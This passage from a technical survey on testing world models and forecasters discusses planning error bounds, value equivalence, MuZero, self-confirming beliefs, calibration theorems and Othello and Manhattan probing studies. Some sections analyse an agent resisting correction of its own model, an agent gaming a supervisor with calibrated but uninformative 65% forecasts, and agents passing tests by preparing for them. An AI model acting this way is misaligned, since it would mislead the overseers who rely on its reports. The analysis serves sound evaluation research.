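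Many of these reversals may be too small to matter. The paper therefore sets a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if the model and reality each prefer their own choice by more than ε. That cannot happen if every value estimate is within ε of the truth. Setting the tight simulation bound equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the longest effective horizon that is guaranteed to be safe:

H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

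With a tolerance of 1, the most an agent can earn in a single step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. A longer horizon may still work in a particular environment, since the formula assumes the worst-case environment.

### Accurate in the wrong places

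Even if the planner does not exploit a model's errors, developers can train the model for the wrong kind of accuracy. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) identified this problem in the usual two-stage method, where developers first train a model to give high probability to the next states they observed, then use it to choose actions that earn reward. A model can predict those states well and still lead to actions that earn little reward.

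*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts images but is too small to capture everything. It may learn to predict the background and neglect a small moving object, because the background fills most of the image and this reduces the average error. But the agent may need to know where the object is going.

Lambert and colleagues deliberately damaged a model to show how little predictive accuracy can guarantee about results. An agent using the original model to balance a pole on a moving cart earned a reward of 176. The researchers then searched for changes to the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would reduce the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, averaged over five trials, while the model's accuracy on data from the agent's own behaviour improved slightly. Because the researchers looked for this failure on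 purpose, the experiment does not show how often it arises in ordinary training. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report in a wider survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of actions.

One remedy is to focus the model's training on the situations that matter. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions near those of an expert, and the agent learned the task from less data. But agents did worse when the training data lay too close to the expert's path, because their models were unreliable after small deviations from it. The method also requires knowing a good path in advance, which is usually what the agent is supposed to find.

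### Wrong predictions that support the right choices

A model can also predict badly without harming the agent's results. Suppose a door leads to a red room with probability 0.9 and to a blue room with probability 0.1, and the model assigns each a probability of 0.5. Its total variation error is 0.4, which is very large by the standards of the simulation lemma. But if both rooms are worth 10 to the agent, the door's value under the model is 10, which is correct.

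Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) generalise this idea in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a worth to each state, the Bellman update is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected worth of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same update for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets. An agent that plans using only those policies and functions will behave identically with either model.

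The equivalence depends on the task. If the red room becomes worth 20 and the blue room worth nothing, the door is worth 18, but the model still gives it a value of 10. Each additional function or policy that a model must handle rules out some of the wrong models, until only the true one is left. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the transition probabilities have 1,900 degrees of freedom. If the model has to be right about every action for ten independent functions, at most 1,000 remain. With twenty independent functions, none do. An agent with a single task may therefore need only a crude model, while one that must handle any task needs an accurate one. This fits the earlier theorems about general agents.

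Grimm and colleagues also prove that the usual training method can miss a model that is perfect for the task. If no available model is exactly right, the one that best predicts transitions trades off accuracy across everything, including details that don't affect any choice. In their experiments on small navigation and control problems, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions, especially when the models had little capacity.

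An evaluator therefore can't always treat a failed prediction test as a fault. A model that can't predict which room lies behind the door would fail such a test, even if it is good enough for the agent's present task. It would pass a test of the door's value, but that test would not show what happens when the rooms' values change.

### What MuZero's model learned

MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, is a prominent example of this approach. Its model predicts future rewards, the value of a position and the moves MuZero itself is likely to make, but not what the board or screen will look like. MuZero uses this model to search through possible sequences of moves, guided by a separate policy network that suggests promising ones.

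*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined whether such a model is value equivalent. The researchers trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft and playing the video game Breakout. The models predicted rewards almost perfectly over very short horizons, but their errors grew steadily over the 5 to 10 steps they were trained to predict, even when the agents followed their own policies.

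The errors were also larger for sequences of actions that the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training gave inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, since errors in its model may keep it from recognising a better policy that its search finds.

He and colleagues then removed the policy network's guidance, so that the search treated all actions alike. They also replaced MuZero's learned estimates of distant rewards with random play inside the model, to isolate the model's contribution. Unguided search failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. It worked to some extent in the pole task, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model. With guidance restored, planning improved on the policy network alone in two of the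 tasks, but not in Breakout.

The policy network seems to help partly by keeping the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. He and colleagues confirmed in the pole task that the model's prediction errors were smaller in guided searches than in unguided ones. They speculate that MuZero succeeds less because it plans with an accurate model than because the model helps it represent values and policies. They tested only three tasks and one training method, so the finding may not extend to the board games or to later systems. But it shows that a successful planner may have a model that fails when the way it searches changes.

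### The case for judging a model by its results

These findings give some support to evaluators who would rather not grade predictions. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that the "most robust evaluation" of a world model is its usefulness downstream. Developers would train an agent inside the model, then test how well it performs in the real world without further training. Yang points out that measures of realism, such as how convincing a generated video looks, may not reflect how useful a model is for planning.

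A downstream test has an advantage over a prediction test, whose writer has to guess which errors matter. An agent that optimises inside the model will find many of the harmful errors, and its real performance will suffer. Harmless errors, such as the wrong mixture of red and blue rooms, don't affect the result. A downstream test would have detected the damage to the model of the cart and pole, which scored slightly higher than the original on a standard measure of accuracy.

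Yang acknowledges that a low score is not enough to identify the cause of failure. In the two-room task, the 39% success rate could have come from a weak planner, a faulty model or problems that could not be solved. Tian and colleagues found a more specific cause in the data, where some recorded positions did not match the images. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised the success rate to 82%. Stopping the search after 11 rounds would have given 56% but left the fault for the next planner to exploit.

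A high score is also limited as evidence about a model, because it measures the model, planner and task together. MuZero's model performs well with one kind of search and badly with another. An evaluator who certified the model based on MuZero's scores could not safely use it with a different planner, or even loosen the constraints on the same planner.

Downstream tests are also hardest to run in the work for which Yang recommends world models, where real trials are expensive, slow or dangerous. A failed trial may be what the model was supposed to prevent. Besides downstream tests, Yang calls for separate tests of a model's dynamics, rewards and tasks, and for research on which of these tests predict success. Downstream success is a good final check on a model for one use, but developers still need prediction tests to find out what to repair and what else they can trust the model to do.

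### What a model check has to specify

A useful check starts by listing the decisions that the model will support. If the model's estimate of each plan's value is within e of the truth, its ranking of two plans is guaranteed to be right only when their predicted values differ by more than 2e. With an effective horizon of 11 steps and a transition error of 0.01, e is 1, so a predicted advantage of 3 guarantees the ranking but an advantage of 1.5 does not. The list should include plans that the actual planner produces with its full search budget, because a random sample may contain none of the plans that exploit the model's errors.

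When the model overestimates a plan's results, the planner is more likely to choose that plan, so evaluators can find the error by carrying out the highest-ranked plans and comparing the results with the predictions. Underestimates lead the planner to reject options, as navigation agent B rejected the tunnel, so evaluators also have to test some of the rejected options.

Finally, the check has to cover as many steps as the agent plans ahead. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that predicted and real movements can diverge quickly after a robot touches something, even if the model's one-step errors are small. One-step tests are enough only if they show that the error is small enough for every relevant state and action.

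## What observations can reveal about a model

Checking a model means comparing its predictions with observations, but an agent's choices help determine which observations exist. In the bridge and tunnel example, the agent kept a false belief through a year of correct predictions because it never took the tunnel. The same can happen to several agents at once, and even to an agent that reasons perfectly.

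### Beliefs about actions never taken

Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe a situation where each player chooses the best response to what they believe the others will do, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. However often the players repeat the game, they see nothing that contradicts their beliefs.

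Suppose a pricing agent sells one machine part a day to the same customer for $100. It believes the customer would buy only half the time at $120, so it would expect to earn $60 a day at that price. In fact the customer would pay up to $150. The customer keeps buying at $100, as the agent predicts each time, and the agent loses $20 a day by not charging $120. It would choose $100 over $120 as long as it believed the chance of a sale at $120 was below 83% (100/120), so an observer can't tell from the sales record whether the agent thinks such a sale is impossible or 80% likely.

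These strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy must be the best response to what the others would really do. They fall short only because the agent has a wrong belief that it never tests.

Knowledge of other people's aims can sometimes replace the missing experiment. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a stricter kind of self-confirming equilibrium, in which players use information about one another's payoffs to predict how others would respond. If the pricing agent knew that the part was worth $150 to the customer, it could infer that the customer would accept $120, but it would have to learn the part's value to the customer from a source other than the sales record.

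Governments can make similar mistakes. The Lucas critique is a warning that economic patterns may not survive a change of policy. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) trace this problem to the same kind of false belief about untried actions.

### An ideal reasoner that never finds out

Better reasoning does not always solve the problem. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, starts with some degree of belief in every environment that a computer program could describe. It updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it, but researchers use it as an ideal of general intelligence.

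Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI can get stuck on almost any behaviour if it starts with the wrong prior (initial beliefs). They take an ordinary prior ξ and a computable policy π, such as "always pull the left lever". They define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. Their "dogmatic prior" mixes ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small positive number.

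ν and ξ assign the same probability to every observation while the agent follows π, so no observation can shift belief between them, and the weight on ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, deviating from π has an expected value of 0 if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is true. The overall expected value of deviating is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent will follow π as long as the expected value of π under ξ is more than ε.

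Suppose ε is 0.01, so the agent is 99% sure that touching the right lever would end all reward. Suppose also that the left lever pays 0.02 on average and the right lever would pay 1. If the agent correctly expects 0.02 from the left lever, it will pull that lever forever, because it values the right one at less than 0.01. It will also predict the left lever's payments correctly.

Nobody would choose this prior on purpose, but the result shows that the choice of prior can matter more for acting than for predicting. For a system that only predicts a computable sequence, swapping one universal prior for another changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such bound holds for AIXI's actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a case in which a dogmatic prior makes AIXI predict only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than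 guessing.

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent samples an environment from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. With ε at 0.01, about one draw in a hundred would come from ξ, and the agent might then try the right lever. But if ν were true, the agent would lose everything with that one pull, and it could not have learned of the danger from any observation made while following π.

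### Why an agent might keep a false model

An agent might also decline a chance to correct its model. The online essay *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* argues that an agent uses its current model to evaluate every action, including changing that model.

In the essay's main example, developers train an agent to expect disaster whenever it does something forbidden, such as deceiving people. They also prevent later training from correcting this expectation when no disaster follows. The agent may learn enough about its own training to represent that the expectation is false. But when it considers removing the error, its current model predicts that the corrected agent would start deceiving people and that disaster would follow, so it rejects the correction.

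This argument requires an odd division within the agent, in which knowing that a prediction is false doesn't change the predictions it plans with. An agent that is merely uncertain usually has the opposite incentive, because it expects to make better choices once it knows more. One commenter on the essay objected that companies reduce their taxes by trial and error, without a perfect model of tax law. Still, even a mild version of this division could mislead an evaluator, because an agent that can report one probability and plan with another may give accurate reports while its choices rest on a mistake.

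### Predictions that change what they predict

So far the agent's predictions have affected only its own actions. When other people respond to a prediction, they can change the outcome that the evaluator will compare it with. *Performative Prediction* (2023) calls this effect performativity and traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that any authoritative economic forecast would influence the economy. Recommendations can be self-fulfilling, while traffic forecasts can prevent the jams they predict.

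Suppose a road has a 90% chance of a jam if an app forecasts no risk, and the chance falls steadily to 10% as the forecast rises to 100%. A forecast of 50% is then correct. At least one forecast is correct whenever the outcome's probability changes continuously with the forecast.

When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, several different forecasts may be accurate. Suppose a hospital gives intensive treatment only to patients whose predicted chance of recovery is at least 50%, and that 80% of treated patients recover but only 20% of the rest. For the same patient, a forecast of 80% would be correct, and so would a forecast of 20%. Both would get the same average score for accuracy, but the 20% forecast would leave the patient much less likely to recover. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always make accurate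 predictions of social events, in a precise statistical sense, however the predictions affect the data. He also shows that these predictions are often undesirable. If an evaluator checks only accuracy, an optimising agent can choose whichever accurate forecast best serves its own objective.

Sometimes no fixed prediction can be right. *Embedded Agency* describes someone mapping a road that is still under construction, while the builders look at the map and build the road to prove it wrong. A forecaster facing such an opponent can still do surprisingly well by choosing forecasts at random.

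### Calibration without knowledge

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, on 20% of the days when she forecasts 20%, and so on. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, measure departures from this standard with the score

C = Σ (ρ(p) − p)² × n(p)/t

Here n(p) is the number of days, out of t, on which she forecast p, and ρ(p) is the share of those days on which it rained. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero.

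A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being informative. Suppose dry and rainy days alternate. The table compares three forecasters by the calibration score and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain).

| Forecast on dry days | Forecast on rainy days | Calibration score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
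| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who says 10% or 90% makes far more useful forecasts than the one who always says 50%, although only the second is perfectly calibrated.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather cannot guarantee calibration by following a fixed rule. An opponent who knows the rule could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, making every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But Foster and Vohra (*Asymptotic Calibration*, 1998) proved that, whatever the weather, a forecaster who randomises can make her calibration score as small as she likes, with probability as close to one as she likes, if she continues for long enough. The opponent may see all her past forecasts but must choose each day's weather before seeing that day's random draw.

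Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof of Foster and Vohra's result that a forecaster can be calibrated whatever the weather does. He treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who decides when it rains. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, she could work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest of N possible forecasts, and be calibrated. Von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games then implies that a single random strategy does equally well against every rainmaker. After N³ days, the expected average gap between forecasts and frequencies is at most 1/N, with half of that allowing for rounding and half for chance variation. Guaranteeing an expected gap of at most 10 percentage points therefore takes 1,000 days, and a gap of at most one point takes a million.

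Stricter versions of the test look for patterns. If the weather alternates between two dry days and two rainy days, a constant 50% forecast matches the overall frequency of rain but fails on the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. The tester could check many such subsets of days separately. But Foster and Vohra explain that a randomised forecasting method can eventually pass any countable list of these checks, including every check a computer program could carry out.

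### What scoring rules add

Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* recommends testing expertise with the Brier score instead of calibration alone. The Brier score adds the calibration score to a measure of how well the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones, so it penalises a forecaster who always says 50%. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true beliefs.

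The tester still needs to know what score to expect. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best anyone can do on average if rain depends on a fair coin, but it is very poor if rain falls on alternating days. The best possible logarithmic score also depends on how unpredictable the weather is. A tester can therefore use proper scoring rules to rank forecasters, but needs further information to establish that any of them knows the true probabilities.

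An informed agent can also pass a calibration test while hiding what it knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an expert whose forecasts influence someone else's decisions. Suppose half of an agent's plans have a 90% chance of success and half have a 40% chance, and its supervisor approves any plan with a forecast of at least 60%. Honest forecasts would get half the plans approved. If the agent instead forecasts 65% for every plan, it remains perfectly calibrated and gets them all approved. Its Brier score would worsen from 0.165 to about 0.228, but an agent optimised more for approval than for its score might accept that.

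### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that the weakness of calibration extends to a very broad class of tests. The theorem covers any test with the following properties:

- The test uses only the forecasts the expert actually made and the outcomes that followed, and it returns a pass or a fail after a finite number of periods.
- An expert who forecasts the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process generates the outcomes. The tester rules out no process in advance.

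If a test passes true experts with probability 1 − ε, a forecaster who knows the test and may choose forecasts at random has a method that passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes. The method requires no knowledge of the process that produces the outcomes. So when a test passes true experts 95% of the time, someone who knows nothing about the process but prepares for the test can also pass at least 95% of the time.

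The proof resembles Hart's. If the forecaster knew the probabilities nature was going to use, it could copy them and pass. This holds even if nature chooses its probabilities at random, because a random mixture of processes is itself a process whose probabilities the forecaster could copy. A minimax theorem then implies that a single strategy works against every process.

Keeping the test secret does not necessarily help. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would still pass this mixture. Shmaya later removed the requirement that the test finish in finite time, for essentially any test that uses only the forecasts made and the outcomes observed.

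Rewards and penalties do not automatically separate informed experts from uninformed ones. Suppose a tester pays an expert $1,000 for forecasts and fines her $10,000 if she fails a test that true forecasts pass 95% of the time. An informed expert expects to gain at least $500. But an uninformed expert can also guarantee an expected gain of at least $500 by choosing her forecasts with the right random method, so both will accept the contract.

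Passing a forecasting test is weak evidence of knowledge if the agent has a reason to prepare for the test and the ability to do so. However, the theorem does not show that ordinary AI systems cheat on such tests, or that they could find the required method.

### Ways round the theorem

The tester can avoid the result by dropping one of its conditions. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) ask the expert for a complete theory, including her forecasts after histories that never occur. A true theory passes their test with probability one, but for every random method of inventing theories, some sequences of outcomes lead to certain rejection. They do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to meet one of those sequences. In versions of the test that can reject a theory in finite time, rejection may take extremely long. AI systems can meet the demand for a complete theory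 more easily than human experts can, because a tester can run a copy of a model on as many imaginary histories as computing time allows.

Testers can also restrict which worlds they treat as possible. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, assume that the order of outcomes does not affect their probability, and construct a test that uninformed experts cannot manipulate. For example, if a valve opens with the same unknown probability on every turn, the tester can ask the expert to name that probability within 0.05 before watching thousands of turns. However an uninformed expert randomises her guess, there is some value of the probability for which she has at most a 10% chance of being right. She also cannot hedge by announcing a mixture, because she has to name one number. But if the valve wears out, the assumption is false, and the test may reject someone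 who understands the valve perfectly.

Comparing rival forecasters is often more practical than testing one alone. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives a 70% chance of rain every day and another gives 50%. If it rains on 70 days out of 100, that record is about 3,700 times more likely under the first forecast than under the second. Al-Najjar and Weinstein proved, according to Foster and Vohra, that such a comparison can identify the informed expert if one of the two knows the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that experts can all pass with false forecasts if none of them knows the truth. If an agent can predict its rival's method, that method also becomes part of a known test, so the comparison works best when the rivals are independent.

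Limits on computing power can also protect a tester, because the ignorant forecaster's method may be too hard to calculate. Foster and Vohra describe a fast test by Fortnow and Vohra in which the outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors. To pass without knowledge, a forecaster would have to factor such numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. But an agent with much more computing power than the tester might manage the calculation and pass a simple test without knowing anything else about the world.

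*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) defines good prediction in terms of a limited tester. A predictor passes if no test in a chosen class has an advantage greater than ε in distinguishing real outcomes from outcomes drawn using the predictor's probabilities. A larger class of tests gives a stronger guarantee. However, the tests cover only observed cases, so all of them could miss the pricing agent's false belief about $120.

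### Testing forecasts by the decisions they support

*The principal-agent approach to testing experts* treats information as a tool for making better decisions. On this view, a tester can ask whether a forecaster's predictions improve a particular decision, and may not need to know whether the forecaster has the true probabilities.

Suppose carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting wet without one is a loss of 3. In the alternating weather, someone who relies on the constant 50% forecast will carry an umbrella every day, for an average loss of 1. Someone who knows only that it rains half the time would do the same, so the forecast doesn't help, even though it is perfectly calibrated. Someone who relies on the forecasts of 10% and 90% will carry an umbrella only on rainy days, which reduces the average loss to 0.5, the same as with perfect forecasts.

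That result depends on the size of the losses. If getting wet is a loss of 20, a 10% chance of rain is enough to justify carrying an umbrella. Someone who uses the 10% and 90% forecasts will then carry one every day and lose 1 a day, while someone with perfect forecasts will still lose an average of 0.5. Passing the decision test shows that a forecast is good enough for one set of stakes, much as value equivalence shows that a model is good enough for one task.

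Judging decisions by their payoffs also brings back the problem of rare failures. Foster and Vohra give the example of fund managers who can look successful for years by taking risks that seldom cause losses. Some financial measures prevent uninformed managers from improving their expected score by departing from a benchmark, but a tester using them still needs a realistic account of losses that have not happened yet.

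### What makes a model check informative

The pricing agent's owner could test a price that the agent rejects by asking for $120 on a few randomly chosen days. If the agent's prediction were correct, each attempt would risk losing a $100 sale, which is a small cost for the information. Testing an avoided action could be disastrous in other settings. If the action causes an accident 5% of the time, the first accident would come after about 20 trials on average. Simulation avoids the accident, but the result depends on how the simulator models the action.

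Random experiments can also misrepresent regular behaviour. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone applying to be a security guard, where the interviewer can predict what the applicant would normally do. The interviewer might miss a single random theft but would reject an applicant with a policy of stealing. Similarly, the customer might tolerate one day at $120 but look for another supplier if that price became permanent. To learn about a policy, the tester may have to maintain it for some time, at greater expense. The agent also must not know when it is exploring, or it may treat the experiment as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

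The tester should also fix the questions before seeing the agent's forecasts. An agent that chooses its own questions can build an excellent record on easy ones. Asking which of two plans is more likely to succeed would also make it harder for the agent in the approval example to give every plan the same 65%. But a fixed list may miss the predictions that matter most, and an agent that learns the list can prepare for it. When forecasts influence outcomes, the tester can seal them until the outcomes are known. This removes the influence during the test, but the forecasts may become less accurate once people start acting on them.

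Some of the questions should concern interventions held out of the agent's training, since models that make the same predictions on all the training data can still make different predictions about a new drug. Like any test set, a held-out intervention becomes much less useful once developers use the result to improve the agent. In medicine or public policy, each new intervention may be expensive or put people at risk.

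Finally, the tester needs evidence that the agent acts on the predictions under test. Suppose the pricing agent reports a 90% chance that the customer would pay $120. If it maximises revenue, it should expect $108 from asking that price, and so raise its price from $100. If it keeps asking for $100, it may be planning with a different probability or have another goal, such as keeping the customer happy.

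A tester with access to the agent's internals can run a more direct test by altering an internal prediction and checking whether the agent's choice changes accordingly. The alteration may put the network into a state it would never reach on its own, so the response may not reflect its normal behaviour. Even if it does, someone still has to translate what the model contains into answers people can check.

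## Experiments that compare task scores with world models

Researchers can compare a network's task scores with its world model most easily in small artificial worlds, where they know the true state at every step. Most of the networks in these experiments only predict the next item in a sequence, such as a move in a game or a turn on a route. They are not optimising agents in the full sense, but the experiments show how much the quality of a network's results can differ from the quality of its world model.

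### Reading a board inside a network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, without the rules or any picture of a board. Its task was to continue a game with any legal move, not to win.

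One version trained on 20 million randomly generated games and another on games from human championships. On games outside the training data, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a new version on the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

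They then used probes to look for the board in the network. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some feature of the world from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. Linear probes, the simplest kind, were wrong about more than 20% of squares in every layer, not much better than their 27% to 29% error on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe reduced the error to 1.7% (about one of the board's 64 squares) for the version trained on random games and 9.4% (about six squares) for the championship version. Its error on an untrained network stayed at about 26%, which shows that the probe was not simply working out the board by itself.

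A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used the board representation. They picked one square, adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output for that square changed from a white disc to a black one, and compared the next predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because later layers also use unaltered information about earlier moves. They could control the network's predictions this way, and concluded that the board representation helped to produce them.

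The linear probes' failure depended on how the researchers had described the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) examined the same network and found that a linear probe works if it is trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. That player's colour changes every turn, so working out whether a disc is black means combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is, in a way that no linear function can. In a later replication, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples.

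### Why legal moves are a weak test

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed that a network can predict legal moves almost every time without having a coherent model of the world. They studied worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They defined a network as recovering such a world if, after every valid sequence, it accepts exactly the continuations that the rules allow. They proved that this is equivalent to predicting exactly the legal next moves after every valid sequence.

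A complete lookup table would satisfy this definition, but the more serious problem for testing is that a network can predict the next move almost perfectly and still be far from recovering the world.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. A move is valid if the column has room. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board. With 1,000 rows, a column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so it has room in 1,000 of its 1,001 possible states. All seven columns have room on (1000/1001)⁷ of the possible boards, or about 99.3%, and on those boards the model's next move is certain to be valid.

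Longer sequences can expose the missing information. Suppose the board has six rows, and two positions differ only in the first column, which holds two discs in one position and four in the other. Every column has room, so the valid next moves are the same. But three more discs would fit in the first column only in the position where it holds two. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two different states, some continuation is valid from one but not the other, once duplicate states have been merged.

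### Compression and distinction

The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. A network with a coherent model should accept the same continuations after both, because what can happen next depends only on the current state. In the main experiments, a network accepted a continuation if it gave every step a probability above 1%. The testers sampled 30 continuations that the network accepted after one sequence. It scored 1 for that pair if it accepted all of them after the other sequence too, and 0 otherwise.

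The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states. The testers find the shortest continuations that are valid after one sequence but not the other, like the three extra discs above. Recall is the share of these that the network correctly accepts after one sequence and rejects after the other. To calculate precision, the testers take the continuations that the network treats differently after the two sequences and find the share that the rules also treat differently.

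The two tests catch different mistakes. The Connect-4 model with equal probabilities accepts everything after every sequence, so it passes every compression test but has a recall of zero. A network that memorised each sequence separately could tell different states apart but fail to recognise when two sequences reach the same state.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks that gave directions in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The origins and destinations came from real taxi rides, but the researchers generated the routes between them. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the length of each street was randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

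The networks performed well on journeys that were not in their training data. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of those from the first network were the shortest possible. The table shows the networks' scores on two standard tests and on the new ones, where 1 is perfect.

| Training routes | Next turn is valid | Probe identifies the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
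|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The next-turn scores are rounded, and no network was perfect. The three networks score almost the same on the standard tests but very differently on the new ones. The random-walk network passes every compression test when the continuations are one turn long, but only half of them when the continuations are longer.

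Some of the low scores could have other explanations. Training only on shortest routes does little to make a network accept turns that are valid but wasteful, so low recall may partly reflect the training task. The compression test is also very strict. If each of the 30 continuations had 50 steps, a network that gave inconsistent answers at only one step in 2,000 would still fail about half the time. A compression score of 0.50 is therefore evidence that the network's world model has errors, but it doesn't show how bad they are.

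The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. They kept the real intersections and added real streets wherever these could explain a route. They added a false street only when a turn matched no real one, choosing the street that made as much of the remaining route valid as possible. The resulting maps contained streets labelled north-west that left an intersection facing east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others.

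Vafa and colleagues took correct routes and added random errors at the same rate as the random-walk network made them. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional slips in an otherwise accurate map would not produce the network's result. The maps drawn from the network's directions show that those directions do not fit a sensible street map. They are not pictures of anything stored in the network, and another method of reconstruction would have drawn different false streets.

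### What happens after a detour

The detour experiment shows the practical effects more clearly. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with another valid turn from which the destination could still be reached. Random detours used any valid turn, while adversarial detours used the one to which the network gave the lowest probability. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

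| Training routes | Type of detour | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest with traffic | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest | Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest with traffic | Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
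| Random walks | Adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The first network's training sequences averaged about 41 steps. If the test routes were about as long, a 1% chance of a detour at each step would leave roughly two thirds of them without a detour. The network's success rate of 69% is close to that, so it probably failed on most routes with even one detour. Its ordinary test score did not reveal this weakness, because without detours the network stayed on the kind of route it had learned.

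The random-walk network coped much better with detours, perhaps because its training had already taken it off efficient routes. It was also much larger than the first network and had about 39 times as much training data. Size alone is not enough, since the network trained on routes with traffic was just as large and had 14 times as much data as the first, yet did no better after detours. The random-walk network's compression score of 0.50 understates its robustness, as it completed 97% of routes when half its turns were random.

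These failures are consistent with the theorem that an observer can extract a world model from a sufficiently competent agent's choices. The theorem applies only to agents that are competent at a much wider range of goals than reaching a destination by a familiar kind of route.

### Othello again, and logic puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The championship version scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. Both completed every game legally when they chose all their own moves. When random legal moves replaced 10% of their choices, the random-games version still completed 97% of games, but the championship version completed only 5%. According to Vafa and colleagues, the two versions had looked similar on earlier tests, though the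 more complex probes had got about one square per board wrong for the random-games version and six for the championship version.

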